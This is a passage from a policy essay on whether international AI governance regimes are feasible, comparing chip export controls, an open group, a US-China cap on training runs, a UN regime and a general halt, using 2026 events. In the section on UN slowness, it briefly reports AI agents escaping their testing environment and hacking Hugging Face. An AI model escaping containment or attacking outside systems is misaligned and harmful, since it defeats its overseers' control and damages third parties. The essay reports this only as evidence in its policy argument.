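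Rules about large sites therefore look verifiable now. Rules about what happens inside these sites could become verifiable if the hosts cooperate and engineers finish the tools. Rules about small experiments may never be verifiable, even with goodwill.

### Who has refused what

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, had taken a similar position in June at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led technology partnership. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he spoke of the "myth of AI global governance" developing in bodies such as the UN, and said that more than 20 countries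 supported an American declaration in favour of lighter regulation.

Trump's reasons were about what he wanted. He said he would not stifle the growth of something "bigger than the industrial revolution", and he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. None of this is a claim that the United States cannot take part in an international regime. North's government gave the same reason as Trump, that it preferred to keep its lead.

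Shortly before Trump's speech, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, appealed for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported the appeal (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

China's absence is harder to interpret, because China publicly supports international governance. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in September 2025, "We support the U.N. playing a central role in AI governance," as quoted in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. In July 2026 President Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. But a government can want the UN to have a central role without wanting binding limits on its own developers. China has not publicly accepted such limits, though it has not rejected them as plainly as Trump has.

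The heads of the leading American AI companies asked governments for more than Trump would accept. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council. Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast incident reporting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists three areas where Amodei wanted states to cooperate: narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; systems for verifying commitments; and common safety tests, with a way to notify other states of serious incidents.

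Neither of them was asking for a general halt, and Amodei opposes one. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

But a company's opposition differs from a state's refusal, because the companies can lobby against a halt but would have to obey one if it became law. Trump has boasted of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and Roytburg reports that the administration has already stalled the release of one Anthropic model. If so, the government has at least some of the powers it would need to hold back other models.

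### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days after the UN speech. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used nearly the same words, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody had explained what sort of incident would justify using the channel.

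Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't describe a specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) observes. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules at the summit. The dispute over chips also continued, and the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions three days before the meeting.

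These agreements are modest, and neither side had to give up anything it valued much. But they show that the two governments can negotiate about AI and announce a result within weeks, so rivalry does not make every US-China agreement on AI infeasible. It is still unclear whether the two could agree on something that required them to give up more.

### How firm the refusals are

In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. In September 2025, under a new president, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports.

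The American position is a choice, because an election can reverse it. Nothing about American data centres or the US Constitution made the earlier policy possible and the later one necessary. But the reversal is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the 2024 resolution was not binding and put no limits on anyone's training runs. The resolution shows that the United States could lead a UN process on AI, but not that an American government of either party would have let foreign inspectors into its companies' data centres.

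Chip policy has changed more often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers, with nearly unrestricted access for 18 close partners, limits for most countries, and tight restrictions on rivals. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. The Trump administration also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, allowed them again in the summer, and announced in December that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Stemplowska's test is whether some incentive would move an agent, and the administration has plainly responded to incentives. As part of the H200 bargain, the US government would take a share of the revenue.

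By contrast, the administration has been consistent in rejecting global governance. It did so in September 2025, June 2026, September 2026 and November 2026, and seems likely to keep refusing. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, a little over two years from now, and nobody knows what his successor will want. If American policy makes a global regime infeasible, that may be true only until then.

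Exactly what the administration has refused also matters. Trump, Landau and Kratsios all objected to control by international bodies. On 23 September 2026 Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A US-led group with published entry conditions and no UN authority over it is not obviously what they rejected. The administration might well refuse that too, because it also wants to keep its lead, but nobody has publicly offered it those terms.

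China's position is less tested. While the United States refuses, China can support a strong UN role without having to open its data centres. Other governments could test that support by asking China to publish the limits and inspections it would accept if the United States accepted the same ones. Publishing them would make China's support easier to believe and give Washington a definite offer to answer.

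### The open group and the pace agreement

The open group would need to track chips and inspect large sites, but so would the chip group if it wanted to know whether its restrictions were working. Inspection might be easier in the open group, because states that joined voluntarily would have agreed to let inspectors in. However, the open group would also give chips to new members, and if they received them before the monitoring worked, the group could spread the capability it was trying to control. To reduce this risk, it could release chips in stages, as each new member passed its inspections.

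Its institutional obstacles are ordinary. Someone has to write the entry conditions, hire inspectors and decide how members share computing time or revenue. The transition would be easiest now, and the group wouldn't need to start from nothing, because the American-led partnerships already hold summits and issue declarations.

The open group is feasible for the United States together with the few places that dominate the chip supply, such as Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading chips, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. It is not feasible for Brazil, whose president called for regulation of AI at the General Assembly just before Trump spoke. The 20 or so states behind the appeal are in between. They could adopt common binding rules for themselves and for any model sold in their markets, which would matter to companies that want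 European customers, but they could not open American data centres.

The chip group's founders could bring this alternative about, and the obstacles are mostly unwillingness and administrative work, so it belongs in the comparison with the chip group. Either could turn out better, since spreading chips more widely may increase the danger of misuse.

A pace agreement involves fewer states but is harder to inspect. If the two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, they could watch each other's largest sites from above and negotiate access to the inside. A general slowdown would require them to detect better methods as well as bigger clusters, which current techniques can't do, so only a cap on training runs is a serious candidate for the next year or two.

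The United States and China could bring about such a cap together, and no other state could. Each fears that the other would cheat, and better inspection could reduce that fear. Trump's wish to preserve American leadership is a separate obstacle that inspection would not address. Bessent has argued that American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But a cap that bound both sides equally might preserve that lead, at least at first, so his argument does not fully make the case against a cap.

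A two-state agreement isn't inclusive, but it is exclusive only if it restricts other states. If the two powers restrained only themselves, other states would be free to do what they could. If they also cut off other states' chip supply to stop them from catching up, the result would be an exclusive regime with China among the favoured members, and the restricted states could demand the same justification that South demands of North.

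### The UN regime and the general halt

The UN has limited power to bind states to an AI regime. The General Assembly can recommend rules but can't impose them. The Security Council can impose obligations, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. So without American consent, a UN regime could bind other states but not the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based.

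Building an inspectorate also takes time, however willing the members are. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and it came into existence in July 1957. For the same reason, a complete system of AI inspection in nearly every country is probably infeasible by the end of 2028, even if nobody refuses to take part. It is feasible over ten years if the major powers take part, so it belongs in a ten-year comparison but not a two-year one.

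A lighter UN regime could start much sooner. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Neither requires anyone to inspect a foreign data centre, and both are feasible now for willing states. They would add to the chip group rather than replace it.

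A general halt is easier to describe than a slower pace, and in some ways easier to verify, since any large training run would be a violation. It would apply the same rule to everyone, so it counts as an inclusive regime even though nobody could develop frontier AI under it. The 2025 treaty's drafters judge that their version would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at the time, but they say the political will for it doesn't exist. They treat the technical and political obstacles separately, while people who call a halt "impossible" often conflate them.

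A halt would have the highest transition costs of the four alternatives. Investors have committed enormous sums to new data centres, and any benefits from stronger systems would be delayed. At the Security Council, Amodei described an AI-assisted discovery that could lead to new gene therapies. A halt could leave existing models in use, which would reduce the loss. Enforcing a halt on research would also raise a moral question, because a government that searched scientists' homes for forbidden papers might fail Buchanan and Keohane's minimal standard.

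The United States and China, together with the chip-making states, could impose a limited halt on large training runs. Any one of them acting alone could stop only its own companies. A limited halt therefore belongs in the comparison, but a reliably enforced worldwide halt to all AI research does not. Amodei and others may be right that a halt would be a mistake. If so, it should be rejected because of its drawbacks, which its critics should set out.

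| Option | Technical and institutional limits | Refusals on record | Transition costs and time | Feasible for | In the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip group | Smuggling and rented computing | China opposes unilateral restrictions | Low; partly in place | The United States and chip-making partners | It is the regime being judged |
| Open group | The same, plus checks on new members | None aimed at this version; the US rejects control by international bodies | Moderate now, rising later; a few years | The United States and chip-making partners | Yes |
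| Pace agreement | Large runs can be checked with access; better methods mostly can't | The US resists new guardrails; China has made no public offer | Delayed products; a year or two for a cap on large runs | The United States and China together | Yes, for a cap on large runs |
| UN regime | Security Council veto; inspectors needed in nearly every country | The US rejects it; China supports a UN role but did not join the appeal for binding measures | Negotiations can run beside other arrangements; several years | The major powers with most other states | Over ten years, not over two |
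| General halt | Small-scale research hard to detect | The US opposes it in effect; Amodei opposes a general pause | Very high; a year or more for large runs | The United States, China and chip-making states | Yes, if limited to large runs |

The times in the table are rough judgements that assume the necessary states are willing. If we added the time it might take to persuade them, we would count their refusals twice, once as a political obstacle and again as a delay.

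If a refusal could rule out an option, China's refusal would count against the chip group, just as South's would have counted against the exclusive regime. Ma told the Security Council in 2025 that states should "firmly oppose unilateralism and protectionism", and China is building its own chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right, the chip group can work for some time without China's consent.

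### A case against strong global governance

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi also argue, in *Global AI Governance* (2024), that strong global governance of AI is out of reach because ambitious proposals for new institutions run into rivalry between states, dysfunctional international organisations and disagreement about priorities. They recommend strengthening the existing collection of weaker bodies. They don't claim that a strong regime would violate a law of nature, but readers could easily take the paper to show that one is impossible, so it helps to consider each obstacle separately.

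Rivalry between states is mostly unwillingness to cooperate. States compete over AI because they want the wealth and military power they expect from it, and they could want those things less or pursue them under common rules. The exception is rivalry that comes from well-founded distrust, which would take better verification to remove.

The trouble with international organisations is more mixed. Countries like Brazil or Kenya can't change the UN veto, so they have to treat it as fixed, but the permanent members could agree to change it or choose not to use it. A permanent member that cites the veto as a reason why a UN regime can't work is citing a power it holds itself.

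Slowness is closer to inability. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that many of the UN's deliberative processes date from the era of telegrams and now have to deal with a technology that changes faster than diplomats can agree. Even willing governments need time to consult one another, and nearly 200 need more time than two. But the UN sometimes acts quickly. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, the UN's scientific panel had published an account of the incident, and the Security Council had held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

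Disagreement about priorities differs from both inability and mere stubbornness. Bengio told the Council that he feared catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned it about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few countries and the rest of the world, and wanted open-source tools to spread the technology more widely. Someone who shares Delangue's fear may sincerely think strict limits would make things worse. Governments that disagree in this way need to argue and compromise, which is difficult but possible.

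Once we sort the grounds this way, only some of them support a claim of infeasibility. Nearly 200 states probably cannot agree quickly on detailed, reliably verified rules. The paper gives much less reason to exclude a smaller agreement that other states can join, or a global one built over a decade. Its recommendation to strengthen existing bodies may still be the best advice for officials who have to work with current governments.

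### When time is short

A better argument for an exclusive regime is that slow alternatives may arrive too late. The research group METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued for ten years, the length would double about 17 times, growing more than 100,000-fold. An inspection regime that began in the tenth year would have missed nearly all of the development it was meant to govern. The hacking of Hugging Face shows that some of the dangers are already here.

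This argument holds even if every state is willing, because a regime that takes ten years to build cannot protect people next year. The comparative benefit clause sets no deadline, but an institution meant to prevent an accident should be compared with others that could be working before the accident happens. It is therefore reasonable to leave a full UN regime off a short list for the next two years.

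How much else the argument removes depends on the period we consider. Suppose that having no agreement is worth 20 a year, as in the earlier example, while the exclusive regime is worth 60 and the inclusive regime 85. Suppose also that the exclusive regime would take one year to set up and the inclusive regime four. Over H years, for H of at least four:

- Exclusive regime only: 20 + 60(H − 1) = 60H − 40
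- No agreement until the inclusive regime starts: 80 + 85(H − 4) = 85H − 260
- Exclusive regime first, then inclusive from the fifth year: 200 + 85(H − 4) = 85H − 140

If the states must choose one regime and keep it, waiting for the inclusive regime is better only if the period is longer than 8.8 years, so someone who expects the critical developments within five years should choose the exclusive regime. But if the states can start with the exclusive regime and switch to the inclusive one later, switching is better than keeping the exclusive regime over any period of H years longer than four, provided that the transition costs are less than 25(H − 4). For a six-year period, they must be less than 50. Urgency is therefore a good reason to start with the regime that can begin soonest, but not to make it permanent.

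The sequence could fail if the first regime became entrenched. After three years of exclusive rules, the favoured states might have a larger lead and even less interest in sharing it. A sunrise clause would reduce this risk, especially if the treaty funded the inspectors in the meantime.

States can also act faster than the usual length of negotiations suggests. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Moscow on a treaty to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty took effect 87 days later. Years of earlier talks had failed, partly over inspections. The three governments succeeded by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. Other states could join, and most did, although France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

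A cap on the largest training runs would follow the same approach, covering what satellites and limited inspections can detect and leaving the rest for later. The 1963 treaty was easier to verify because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a data centre may be used for many things. A similar AI agreement might therefore take longer than 87 days, but it wouldn't have to wait ten years for a worldwide inspectorate.

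Fast progress also makes some alternatives more urgent. If each year's methods need fewer chips for the same result, a halt or a cap on large runs becomes harder to verify the longer states wait. The chip group's restrictions also weaken as restricted states learn to do more with the chips they have, or to make their own. If states leave the limited halt and the cap for a later decade because they look politically difficult today, inspectors may by then have lost much of their ability to enforce them.
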